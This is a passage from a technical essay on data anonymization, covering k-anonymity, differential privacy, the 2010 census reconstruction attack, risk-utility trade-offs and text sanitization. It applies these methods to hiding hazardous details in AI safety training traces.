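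With k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% of the shared people in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. These figures include people whom one table alone would have exposed, and they assume that the attacker always finds the right group. For one anonymization method, which replaces values with group averages, a simple search found the right group only about 70% of the time.

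The results for the two datasets differ partly because Adult has 14 occupations and IPUMS has 247. With only 14 possibilities, two large groups may each contain most of them, and the groups' lists of occupations will then overlap heavily. Ganta and colleagues then repeated the IPUMS test with industry and income as the secret. The loss of anonymity followed the secret's entropy, a measure of how evenly people are spread over the possible values, more closely than it followed the number of values.

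That result is a problem for anyone hiding a technical detail. Having many plausible values makes a detail harder to guess from one vague description but easier to recover from two, because two independent lists of candidates are less likely to share a wrong answer when there are more values to draw from.

The share of people exposed fell as the group size k rose. Going from two releases to three or four exposed significantly more people when k was small but made little difference when k was large, because the lists for large groups still had several values in common.

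Ganta and colleagues did not call any of this a flaw in k-anonymity, because its designers had not meant it for independent releases. That is fair to the designers, but a publisher cannot control whether someone else releases data about the same people.

### Stricter rules and larger groups

k-anonymity allows everyone in a group to have the same condition, as the two asthma patients did in the earlier table. As a remedy, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-diversity*, proposed l-diversity, which requires variety. In the version that Ganta and colleagues tested, every group must satisfy

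−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l

where p(s) is the share of the group with sensitive value s. The left side is the group's entropy. A group with l equally common values meets the rule exactly, and a group in which one value dominates needs more values to pass. By this measure Alice's groups are worth about 2.8 and 3.8 equally common conditions, so both would pass with l = 2.

They would pass and the employer would still learn her diagnosis, because two groups with five different conditions each can have just one condition in common.

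A second rule, t-closeness, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to differ from the mix in the whole table by at most t. An attacker who finds Alice's group then learns little more about her than the table shows about everyone.

Both rules did better than plain k-anonymity in the experiment, but Ganta and colleagues still found considerable breaches under each. The rules also produced much larger groups. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, close to 450 with l-diversity added (l = 5) and close to 1,300 with t-closeness (t = 0.4). A researcher who wants to relate occupation to age or education can do much less with groups of 1,300 than with groups of 45.

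### Differential privacy

k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness are all conditions on the published table. Differential privacy, which the United States Census Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, is a condition on the procedure that produces the output. The procedure, K, must be random. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. K is ε-differentially private if

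Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from K's own random choices. ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the data.

Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* describes a survey with a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each person secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. Someone whose true answer is yes reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether a single "yes" is true, but a researcher can estimate the overall share of true yeses because the coins' effect is known.

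Suppose two hospitals each ask Alice this question, she flips new coins each time, and they publish her answers. Two yeses have probability 9/16 if the truth is yes and 1/16 if it is no. The ratio is 9, so the privacy loss is ln 9, which is ln 3 + ln 3. The lecture notes *Properties of DP* (2021) prove the general rule that two releases with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The next table shows the worst case for Alice, in which every hospital gets a "yes", for an attacker who initially believes there is a 50% or 1% chance that the truth is yes.

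| Releases | Total ε | Ratio | Belief, starting at 50% | Belief, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 | 90% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 27 | 96% | 21% |
| 10 | 11.0 | 59,049 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Differential privacy therefore also weakens with each release, but by an amount that the publishers can calculate in advance. If two hospitals want to keep the total ε at ln 3, each can use half. Their results become less accurate, because a hospital that publishes a count of patients must double the standard deviation of the random noise it adds, from about 1.3 patients to about 2.6. The ε values also add up when a single system answers many questions and leaks a little with each.

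The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. Suppose an attacker compares two possibilities that differ only in Alice's record. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the output equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two possibilities. Voter lists, newspapers and other hospitals' tables can change the prior odds, but they cannot raise the ratio above e^ε, even if the attacker knows every record except Alice's.

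Knowing the method does not help an attacker either, as long as the random draws stay secret. Cohen's downcoding attack fails because a differentially private procedure would have been almost as likely to produce the same output if Alice's record had been different. Further processing cannot undo the protection, as long as it does not use the original data.

Differential privacy rules out the usual way of generalizing text. Its definition implies that an output impossible for one database must be impossible for every other. If a fixed rule always turns "230 °C" into "hot" and "150 °C" into "gentle", changing one trace from 230 °C to 150 °C makes the old output impossible, so the rewritten traces are not differentially private for any ε. A developer could instead publish noisy statistics, or train a model with noise added and withhold the traces. Ganta and colleagues left open whether some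 other method could resist outside knowledge without randomness.

### When the lesson is the hazard

A strong guarantee about each record is still compatible with an attacker learning a great deal from the dataset. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains this with a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. The finding has harmed her, but it would have done so even if her record had not been in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of harm and isn't supposed to, because the finding is the reason for doing the study. (It may also help Mary, who can now decide to quit.)

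A hazardous technical detail is like the finding, not like Mary's record. Suppose a thousand baking traces all include the trick of holding back some of the water. If a developer removed any one of them, the other 999 would still contain the trick, so a differentially private procedure may reveal it, just as it may reveal that smoking causes cancer.

The right test for a hazardous detail is the earlier relative one, which compares an attacker's chances with and without the release. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a similar standard for personal data in 1977, but Dwork and Naor proved that useful data cannot meet it. In Dwork's example, an attacker knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, so a table of average heights reveals Turing's height, whether or not he is in the table. Differential privacy replaced Dalenius's standard with one that a publisher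 can meet. It limits only how much a person's own record adds to what an attacker can learn. That is sensible for people deciding whether to join a study, but it doesn't measure how much the whole release helps an attacker reconstruct a dangerous procedure.

The formula also shows how the protection weakens with repetition. If two databases differ in k records instead of one, the limit on the ratio rises from e^ε to e^(kε). (Here k counts the records that differ, not the size of a group in a k-anonymous table.) At ε = 0.1, a strict setting, the limit is about 1.1 for one record, 2.7 for ten and 22,000 for a hundred. Dwork expected this and wrote that privacy bounds should "disintegrate with increasing group size", since the point of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. Because these are upper limits, a value of 22,000 does not mean that the detail will leak, but it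 provides no useful assurance that it won't.

Noise that hides one record can be far too small to hide a fact that many records share. Suppose an attacker receives a noisy count of how many of ten traces use the water trick. All ten traces came from the same model, so the true count is either 0 or 10. With ε = ln 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2. An attacker who guesses 10 whenever the noisy count is above 5, and 0 otherwise, will be right more than 98% of the time.

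Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, two of the inventors of l-diversity, based a wider criticism on this kind of dependence between records. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), they disputed the popular claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about how the data arose. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), which traces the dispute, quotes the statement in their follow-up paper that differential privacy "assumes independence between records".

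Whether differential privacy requires independent records depends on what the guarantee is for. *Properties of DP* gives a theorem that holds without independence. Whatever an attacker believes beforehand, including that the records are related, the attacker reaches nearly the same conclusions about Alice whether or not the procedure used her record. But if Alice's relatives are in the data and share her condition, the attacker may learn her condition even without her record. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) likewise says that differential privacy deliberately does not protect against such inferences.

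People can reasonably disagree about whether learning Alice's condition from her relatives' records violates her privacy. That disagreement hardly matters for hazardous details. The harm from revealing a procedure doesn't depend on which trace revealed it, so Kifer and Machanavajjhala's concern about inference from related records is the relevant one.

A developer could try to repair the guarantee by treating all the traces that share a detail as one record and adding enough noise to hide the whole group. This might be practical if the detail occurs in 100 traces out of 100,000, though the model would learn very little else from those 100. If the detail is in every trace, the group is the whole dataset. With ε = 0.1 for the group, training on any two datasets of that size would have to produce each result with probabilities within about 10% of each other. The traces could then have almost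 no effect on the model, which defeats the purpose of training. The developer would also have to know which traces share the detail.

### What noisy training does to repeated facts

Developers can apply differential privacy to a language model by limiting how much each training example can change the model and adding noise to every update. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must recur before a model trained this way learns it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on made-up facts such as the capitals of fictional places, and went through the data 15 times.

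Without noise, GPT-2 could recall facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and below it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

This is much better protection than the formula guarantees. At ε = 30, the limit on the ratio is about ten trillion for a single example, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, yet the noise still hid facts that appeared 30 times per pass. However, the test used only five facts at each frequency, and it measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer without including a determined attacker. The facts were also arbitrary. Real technical details usually fit with what a model has already learned, which probably makes them easier to learn.

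The noise also hides useful facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products launched after its original training. When the model wrote articles on those AI topics, an automated check found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training, 31.6% after training at ε = 8, and 32.9% with no further training. The model apparently learned nothing useful from the AI articles at ε = 8.

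Training on web text differs because common facts recur far more than 60 times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma* a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They prompted it with openings from about a million training samples and detected no memorized continuations, though a random sample can miss passages that a targeted attack would find. The guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the limit on the ratio rises from about 7 to about 1.2 million.

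VaultGemma nevertheless seems to have learned facts that many documents share. In Ramesh and colleagues' test on AI topics, the check supported 43.2% of its claims, compared with 27.7% for a version of GPT-2 that predates most of those topics and 51.9% for Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy. Better training methods since 2019 may explain part of VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2, and the two scored about the same on science topics. Still, the result on AI topics fits the smoking example, since the model picked up some of what its training documents had in common without visibly copying them.

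### One detail, blurred many ways

Differential privacy at least measures how much protection is lost through repeated releases. Repetition can also badly weaken ordinary generalization, which provides no such measure. Suppose a bread recipe calls for 230 °C and a rewriting model replaces the temperature with a 60-degree range in every trace. One trace gives 200–260, another 180–240 and a third 225–285. Each range is as vague as the developer wanted, but someone who combines all three can narrow the temperature to 225–240.

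If the rewriter places each 60-degree range at random around the true temperature, the part common to n traces has an average width of 2 × 60/(n + 1) degrees. That is 40 degrees for two traces, 20 for five and just over 1 for a hundred. A baker hardly needs more precision than 20 degrees, so five traces may be enough to find a temperature that works. To keep the common part 60 degrees wide on average after eleven traces, each range would have to be 360 degrees wide, which is too wide for anyone to learn to bake from.

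Steps leak in a similar way. One trace might include adding the water in stages, another reserving some of an ingredient, and another finishing the dough after the first kneading. A reader who compares them can guess the water trick, though none of them describes it. In the test by Xu and colleagues, agents did a little better with eight protected traces than with one, which is weak evidence of the same effect.

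The attack is less reliable on text than on hospital tables. The attacker must recognize that the traces concern the same procedure, as the employer could recognize Alice's group. Rye and baguettes have different true temperatures, so combining traces about them could leave a wrong range or none. One mistake by the rewriter could also exclude the true temperature, though an attacker with many traces could look for the temperature that fits most of them.

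If every trace gives the same blurred range for the oven temperature, 200–260, a thousand traces reveal no more about it than one does. Blurring details this consistently requires the rewriter to recognize the same detail whenever it appears. Dwork describes a similar difficulty with databases that add fresh noise to every answer. An attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. Storing the first answer for reuse doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can reword the question so that the system treats it as new. A rewriting model that handles traces one at a time may likewise fail to link requests for "a crusty loaf" and "a white boule" that lead to the same oven setting.

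Even perfect consistency protects only one developer's data. If one developer always writes a temperature as 190–250 and another always writes it as 225–285, anyone with both datasets can narrow it to 225–250. The two could prevent this by agreeing on their ranges first, but they would have to share a list of the details they most want to hide.

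## The price of protection: the United States census

Widening the temperature range in a recipe hides the true setting better but leaves a reader or a model less to learn from. Statistical agencies have faced this trade-off for decades, and the United States Census Bureau has had the most public argument about it. The Bureau attacked its own tables from the 2010 census, concluded that their protection had failed, and added random noise to local population counts in the 2020 census. Critics have disputed both the attack and the use of noise.

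### Plotting risk against usefulness

Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, proposed plotting the disclosure risk of each possible release of a dataset against its usefulness. The publisher has to choose how to measure each. Risk might be the share of records an attacker can link to a name, and usefulness might be how precisely a researcher can estimate an average.

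Suppose a table lists sixty patients, one of each age from 20 to 79. An attacker knows a neighbor's age and that the neighbor is in the table. A researcher wants the patients' ages and estimates each one as the midpoint of the age band the table gives.

| Ages in the released table | Attacker's chance of picking the right record | Researcher's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0 years |
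| 5-year bands | 20% | 1.2 years |
| 10-year bands | 10% | 2.5 years |
| 20-year bands | 5% | 5 years |
| None | 1.7% | 15 years |
| Exact for every second patient, none for the rest | 52% | 7.5 years |

Coarser bands lower both risk and accuracy. The option in the last row has higher risk and lower accuracy than 5-year bands, so nobody should choose it. Discarding all such options leaves the risk-utility frontier, the lowest risk achievable at each level of usefulness. Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, took the idea from finance, where an investor on the frontier cannot expect a higher return without accepting more risk.

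The amount of usefulness lost for a given reduction in risk can vary a lot along the frontier. Duncan and colleagues plotted the results of an experiment on 64,998 housing survey records, in which researchers added noise and then tried to link 771 unusual records back to the originals. Raising the variance of the noise from about a quarter of the data's own variance to nine times as much cut the usefulness score from 0.81 to 0.10 but reduced the risk only slightly.

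A frontier does not determine which point on it a publisher should choose. Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011), in *Risk-utility paradigms for statistical disclosure limitation*, considered such charts powerful for thinking about the problem but inadequate as a basis for acting on it.

### Why enough totals give away the records

A census publishes mostly totals, which can reveal individual answers when combined, even though they seem safer than individual records. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each answer a yes-or-no question, and an agency publishes the number of yeses for each pair: one for Ann and Ben, one for Ben and Cal, and two for Ann and Cal. Each total covers two people, but together they reveal that only Ben said no.

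Adding a little noise to the totals may not prevent reconstruction. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of n yes-or-no values and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". They proved that if the error in every answer is much smaller than √n, the attacker can rebuild nearly the whole database with a feasible amount of computing. A guess at the database that is wrong about many people will usually give counts that are off by around √n for some randomly chosen groups. With enough questions, every such guess conflicts with at least one answer, so any guess that fits all the answers must be close to the truth.

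For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors well below 1% of the population offer no protection against an attacker who asks enough questions. Dinur and Nissim also showed that noise only slightly above √n can protect against an attacker with limited computing time. Their attacker chooses the questions, but a census agency chooses which tables to publish, so whether real tables contain enough answers has to be tested.

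### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Bureau protected its 2010 tables mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many for single census blocks, some with only one resident. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and giving no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

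In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether individual records could still be reconstructed from the tables. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These count the people in each block by various combinations of sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, and give finer ages for census tracts, which are larger than blocks. The team treated each count as an equation and used standard optimization software to find individual records that satisfied all the equations.

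One census block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had sixteen residents. The tables give their sexes and age bands and show that four were white, twelve were Black and none were Hispanic. They also list the white residents by sex and age band. Only one set of sixteen records fits these tables. It contains a single man aged 67 to 69, who is white, so anyone who knows that a man of that age lived there can learn how the census recorded his race.

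A second program calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. Seventy percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people (31% of the population), had only one solution, and an outsider can confirm this from public data alone. The rebuilt records for these blocks exactly match the swapped records, except that ages are in 38 bands. The swapped records could still differ from people's original answers, but in practice swapping had changed little. Across the country, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched an original record when ages were in bands, and 46.6% matched on exact age.

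The rebuilt records had no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to data bought from four companies. They used the confidential census file to check whether each link gave the named person the right race and ethnicity. They also simulated an attacker whose data on names, addresses, sexes and ages was as accurate as the census itself.

| Attacker's outside data | Linked to a rebuilt record | Confirmed correct | Share of links that were correct |
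|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 57.9% | 23.9% | 41.2% |
| As accurate as the census | 97.0% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to earlier Bureau results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each linking people to different records. The objection is fair for exact ages, since many arrangements of single years fit the same bands, but it fails for the 97 million people in blocks with one solution. Nationally, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file once ages are grouped into bands. More tables would reduce the uncertainty further. When Abowd and colleagues went from 32 sets of tables to 34, the number of people in blocks with one solution rose by 14 million.

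### Could it be chance?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, made the more damaging objection that the Bureau had not compared its reconstruction or re-identification rate with what guessing would achieve. In the version of the experiment they examined, 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity, and the Bureau claimed to have re-identified 17% of the population by using commercial data.

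Ruggles and Van Riper therefore filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right for 77.8% of people, so about 41% of guesses should match on age, sex, race and ethnicity, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%. They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where reconstruction ought to be harder but chance matches are more common.

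*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) similarly argues that guessing the majority race of a block is not an attack, because the Bureau publishes the tables so that people can make such inferences.

Abowd and colleagues replied first that the simulation counted matches too generously. It treated a guess of "woman, 40" as correct if any 40-year-old woman lived on the block, so one such woman could make ten identical guesses correct. Their own method matches each real person at most once.

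Their main reply is that guessing the majority almost never works for people who differ from their neighbors. They agree that it does about as well as reconstruction for the population as a whole, and with commercial data guessing did slightly better, at 45.9% correct against 41.2%. The team singled out 3.4 million people who were the only person of their sex and age band on the block, whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there, and whose block had only one solution. The next table gives the share of correct links for an attacker with accurate outside data.

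| Method | Everyone | The 3.4 million who stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3% | 20.2% |

These are real disclosures under the relative test in NIST's guidance, because if one of these people had not answered the census, the attacker would have had no record to find.

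So Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the national match rates prove very little, but wrong to conclude that reconstruction does hardly better than "a roll of the dice". Still, the proven breach is much smaller than the headline figures. Among the people who stand out, the attack was correct for 2.3 million (0.7% of the population) with accurate outside data, and for 560,000 with commercial data. Its accuracy for that group with commercial data was again about 95%, counting only people whose block was correct in that data. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band, and an attacker could not easily tell which ones, so a real attacker would have had good reason to doubt any particular match.

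The critics also point out in *It's None of Their Damn Business* that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues answer that a similar attack could reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. That seems plausible, but they didn't try such an attack.

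### Noise in the 2020 census

According to *Equitable differential privacy*, Bureau staff began discussing differential privacy in 2016, and the simulated attack persuaded them that the old protections were too risky. In June 2021 the Bureau set its privacy budget, the total ε that limits one person's effect on the results, at 19.61 for the data states use to draw voting districts. Of that total, 17.14 was for records of people and 2.47 was for housing.

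These values are so large that the formal limit guarantees very little. At ε = 17.14, it allows a ratio of probabilities of about 28 million. But the Bureau divides the budget among many tables and levels of geography, so the counts for a single block get only a small part of it and a good deal of noise. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well this protects people in practice.

Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 data through the 2020 system, using the settings the Bureau later approved for its more detailed tables, and then repeated their attack. For comparison, they tried swapping 5% and 50% of households. The middle columns show how many rebuilt records matched an original record when ages were grouped into bands. The last column shows how often an attacker with accurate outside data was right about the people who stand out.

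| Protection | Blocks of 1–9 people | Blocks of 1,000 or more | All blocks | Correct about people who stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 74.0% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| 5% swapped | 94.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 50% swapped | 53.0% | 76.4% | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 8.0% | 76.0% | 36.6% | 21.8% |

The 2020 system reduced the attacker to roughly the success rate of proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households came nowhere near that.

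The same table shows that the protection made the data less accurate. In the smallest blocks, 92% of the records behind the new tables matched no original record, so the tables describe those blocks very poorly. They describe the largest blocks much better, because a given amount of noise matters less in a bigger count. Ruggles and Van Riper expect the errors to make census data significantly less useful for social, economic and health research, much of which concerns small places or small groups.

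The Bureau's defenders reply that few people need an accurate count for a single tiny block, and that the Bureau tuned the system for the larger areas people use, especially voting districts. Abowd and colleagues also argue that the alternatives were worse. Swapping 5% of households kept the tables about as accurate as in 2010 but gave almost no protection, while swapping 50% made most statistics far less accurate than the new system did. Suppression under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables.

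That is a good case for noise if the Bureau had to stop this attack. The critics mainly dispute whether it had to, since only the Bureau is known to have carried the attack out. The review *Anonymization* also reports that no other successful attack of this kind on real published statistics is known. A frontier can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about how much accuracy the protection is worth.

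In June 2026, a new order banned the Bureau from using statistical noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Officials conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) warned in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* that detail on race and ethnicity could be among the losses. Without noise, the Bureau has to rely more on broader categories and on withholding tables, and the suppression test suggests how much information can be lost that way.

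### How much does generalization buy?

Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, asked whether generalization offers a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than deleting a column. They used the 45,222 usable records in Adult, the same census sample as Ganta and colleagues. In one test, an attacker who knew a person's age, sex and race tried to learn the person's occupation. A publisher could protect occupations completely by deleting either that column or the other three. Generalizing the three columns instead is worthwhile only if it helps researchers more than it helps the attacker.

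With the three columns deleted, the attacker could guess the most common occupation and be right 13.3% of the time. The original table raised this to 23.7%. k-anonymity with k = 1,000 lowered it only to 22.2%, and the strictest useful settings of l-diversity and t-closeness lowered it to about 17%. A researcher who used the generalized tables to predict marital status did worse than one who used a table without occupations. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that gaining even a little privacy through generalization requires "almost complete destruction" of the data's value to researchers.

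The k-anonymity result is striking, but this test could hardly have shown that generalization is useful. The researcher predicted marital status correctly 69.5% of the time with the full table and 69.3% with occupations deleted. Even a perfect method of protection could therefore have been only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than deletion.

Li and Li objected to the comparison itself because Brickell and Shmatikov let the researcher, but not the attacker, see further columns such as education. When predicting occupation without age, sex and race, the researcher was therefore right 30.2% of the time and the attacker 13.3%. The attacker had more left to learn, so any release was likely to help the attacker more.

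They also argued against subtracting one person's loss of privacy from society's gain in knowledge. If data show that half the people near a small town have cancer, officials can look for the cause. If the data show that one of two particular records belongs to a cancer patient, researchers learn nothing useful, but two people may suffer. Li and Li therefore measured privacy by the worst-protected person and usefulness by the average error in statistics about large groups. On the Adult data, t-closeness gave better trade-offs than k-anonymity or l-diversity, though they stressed that other measures could change this result.

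Their reply undermines the claim that generalization destroys nearly all of a dataset's value. But it does not show that k-anonymity protects data well, since k-anonymity barely slowed the attacker in Brickell and Shmatikov's test.

### What a frontier for hazardous text would measure

For hazardous text, the risk axis would have to measure how much the generalized traces improve an attacker's chance of getting a procedure to work, whether with the original details or substitutes. The test should give the attacker the whole dataset and allow repeated attempts.

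An average over all the hidden details would be misleading in the same way as the census's national match rates. Suppose a baker can guess 95 of 100 hidden details without help and learns the other five, including the water trick, from the traces. The baker's score rises only from 95% to 100%, although the traces have revealed everything worth hiding. The risk score should therefore be based on the details that are hardest to guess and most dangerous to reveal, and on the attacker who gains most from the traces. For personal data, the worst case is the worst-protected person. A hazardous procedure can harm many people who have no connection with the data, so the score should also reflect how much damage a successful reconstruction could do.

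The usefulness axis would have to measure how well a model performs after training on the traces, for example how reliably it refuses dangerous requests while still helping with harmless ones. Brickell and Shmatikov's test suggests including a model trained on traces with the details deleted. If that model performs as well as one trained on generalized traces, generalization adds risk for no benefit. A model trained on the original traces would show how much usefulness deleting the details loses.

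The trade-off could be less severe for safety data than it was for the census. Many census users want accurate counts for small places, which the attacker also needs. By contrast, a model can probably learn to refuse a request without knowing the oven temperature, as the experiment that cut safety traces to three sentences suggests. A detector that has to distinguish vague instructions from workable ones may need more detail, so each use of the traces would need its own trade-off curve.

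Drawing such a curve would take several versions of the same traces, such as ones with temperature ranges of 20, 60 and 180 degrees. Researchers would have to attack each version and train a model on it, because a single version gives only one point and cannot show whether a little more blurring would have harmed the model's performance slightly or severely.

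## Sanitized free text when the attacker has a language model

A statistician can list which of a census table's fixed columns to make less precise, but safety traces are prose, and any sentence may reveal the detail a developer wants to hide. A person used to have to read all of the text to exploit such clues. Language models can now do that reading cheaply and in bulk, though researchers have also used them to build better defenses.

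### Why prose is harder to generalize than a table

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that removing secrets from text works only if someone can specify the secrets in advance and recognize them wherever they occur. A phone number written in digits meets both conditions, but most secrets in prose do not.

In Brown and colleagues' main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later messages Charlie about the divorce. If a publisher deletes Alice's messages, Bob's message to Charlie still reveals the secret. If the publisher deletes that too, most readers would still guess it from the question about custody, even though the question never mentions divorce. Brown and colleagues concluded that "secrets have no borders", and that removing every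 possible clue might leave almost no text.

Sometimes the clue depends on knowledge outside the text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after final exams. It names no place, but anyone who remembers the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl can work out that the writer lived in Glendale. In another example, a writer mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. A tool that blurs only one of these statements doesn't hide the writer's age, because the other still reveals it.

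k-anonymity can't easily deal with such text, for the same reason that it struggles with film ratings: nobody can list the revealing attributes in advance.

Brown and colleagues were writing about software that tags words by category, and they thought the algorithms of the time could not understand context. Language models have since become much better at this, which weakens Brown and colleagues' case that nobody can automate the removal of contextual clues. It also lets an attacker automate the search for those clues.

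### How much a removal tool leaves behind

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could learn from sanitized text in two datasets. MedQA contains questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each with a paragraph about a patient. WildChat contains a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

A language model first split each text into single claims, for example that a patient's lungs sounded normal. The attacker received three randomly chosen claims from the original, reworded to imitate what an acquaintance might know. A search program that matches meaning instead of exact words then looked for the sanitized text that best fitted those claims. Finally, a language model compared that text with the original and rated how much of each original claim the sanitized text still supported.

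The next table gives the results for MedQA. The last column shows how often a language model answered the exam questions correctly using the protected paragraphs.

| Protection | Information still inferable | Correct exam answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure removal tool | 74% | 67% |
| Sanitizing and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% |
| Replacing personal disclosures with vaguer phrases | 45% | 62% |
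| Three rounds of rewriting against a simulated attacker | 47% | 62% |
| New paragraphs from a model trained on the originals | 48% | 61% |
| The same, with differential privacy at ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| The same, with differential privacy at ε = 3 | 8% | 41% |
| Deleting the paragraph | not measured | 44% |

The commercial tool left 74% of the information unprotected in both MedQA and WildChat. The attacker could infer about 20% of a MedQA paragraph from the three claims alone, so the original text added about 65 percentage points to what the attacker knew, and the sanitized text added about 54. By the relative test, the tool removed only about a sixth of the help that the text gave the attacker.

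The 74% counts every claim equally, including trivial ones, and is not the share of patients identified. Exam questions also contain few of the names and addresses that the tool looks for. The test is therefore harsh on the tool, but it is still a fair way to test the belief that removing identifiers protects the rest of a text.

Xin and colleagues also tried a common privacy measure based on shared wording. On a scale where 1 means fully private, the unprotected MedQA text scored 0.71 on this measure and 0.15 on their own. A developer who checked generalized traces by searching for the original phrases could be misled in the same way. Measured leakage also depends on the quality of the judge, and the tool's rose from 74% to 82% when GPT-4o replaced a smaller model in that role.

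Differential privacy protected the text far better, even at ε = 1,024, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. But the model did slightly better on the exam with no paragraph at all than with the paragraphs this method produced. In one example, a patient's physical examination "reveals no abnormalities" and then finds widespread tenderness and an abdominal mass. On WildChat at ε = 3, the mix of topics in the generated conversations was further from the original than an even spread over all topics would have been. The generator was GPT-2, so a newer model might produce better text at the same ε.

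### Removing only what a policy forbids

Xin and colleagues treated every claim as a secret, whereas a developer wants to hide some details and keep the rest. *RedacBench* tests this selective task. Its texts are 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and 36 student essays. Its policies on what to hide range from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information.

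For each text, the benchmark lists propositions, which are small units of information that the text states or implies. For example, if a writer attended a company's internal meeting, one proposition might be that the writer works there. A language model drafted the propositions and policies, and two experts corrected them and marked which propositions each policy forbids.

After a model redacts a text, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether a reader could still infer each proposition. Security is the share of forbidden propositions that are no longer inferable, and usefulness is the share of permitted ones that still are. In checks, the judge missed 1.45% of the propositions that the original texts supported and wrongly accepted 2.62% of those whose evidence the researchers had removed.

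| Method (security / usefulness) | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking words | 39% / 80% | 42% / 76% | 45% / 78% |
| One rewrite | 72% / 49% | 63% / 57% | 60% / 69% |
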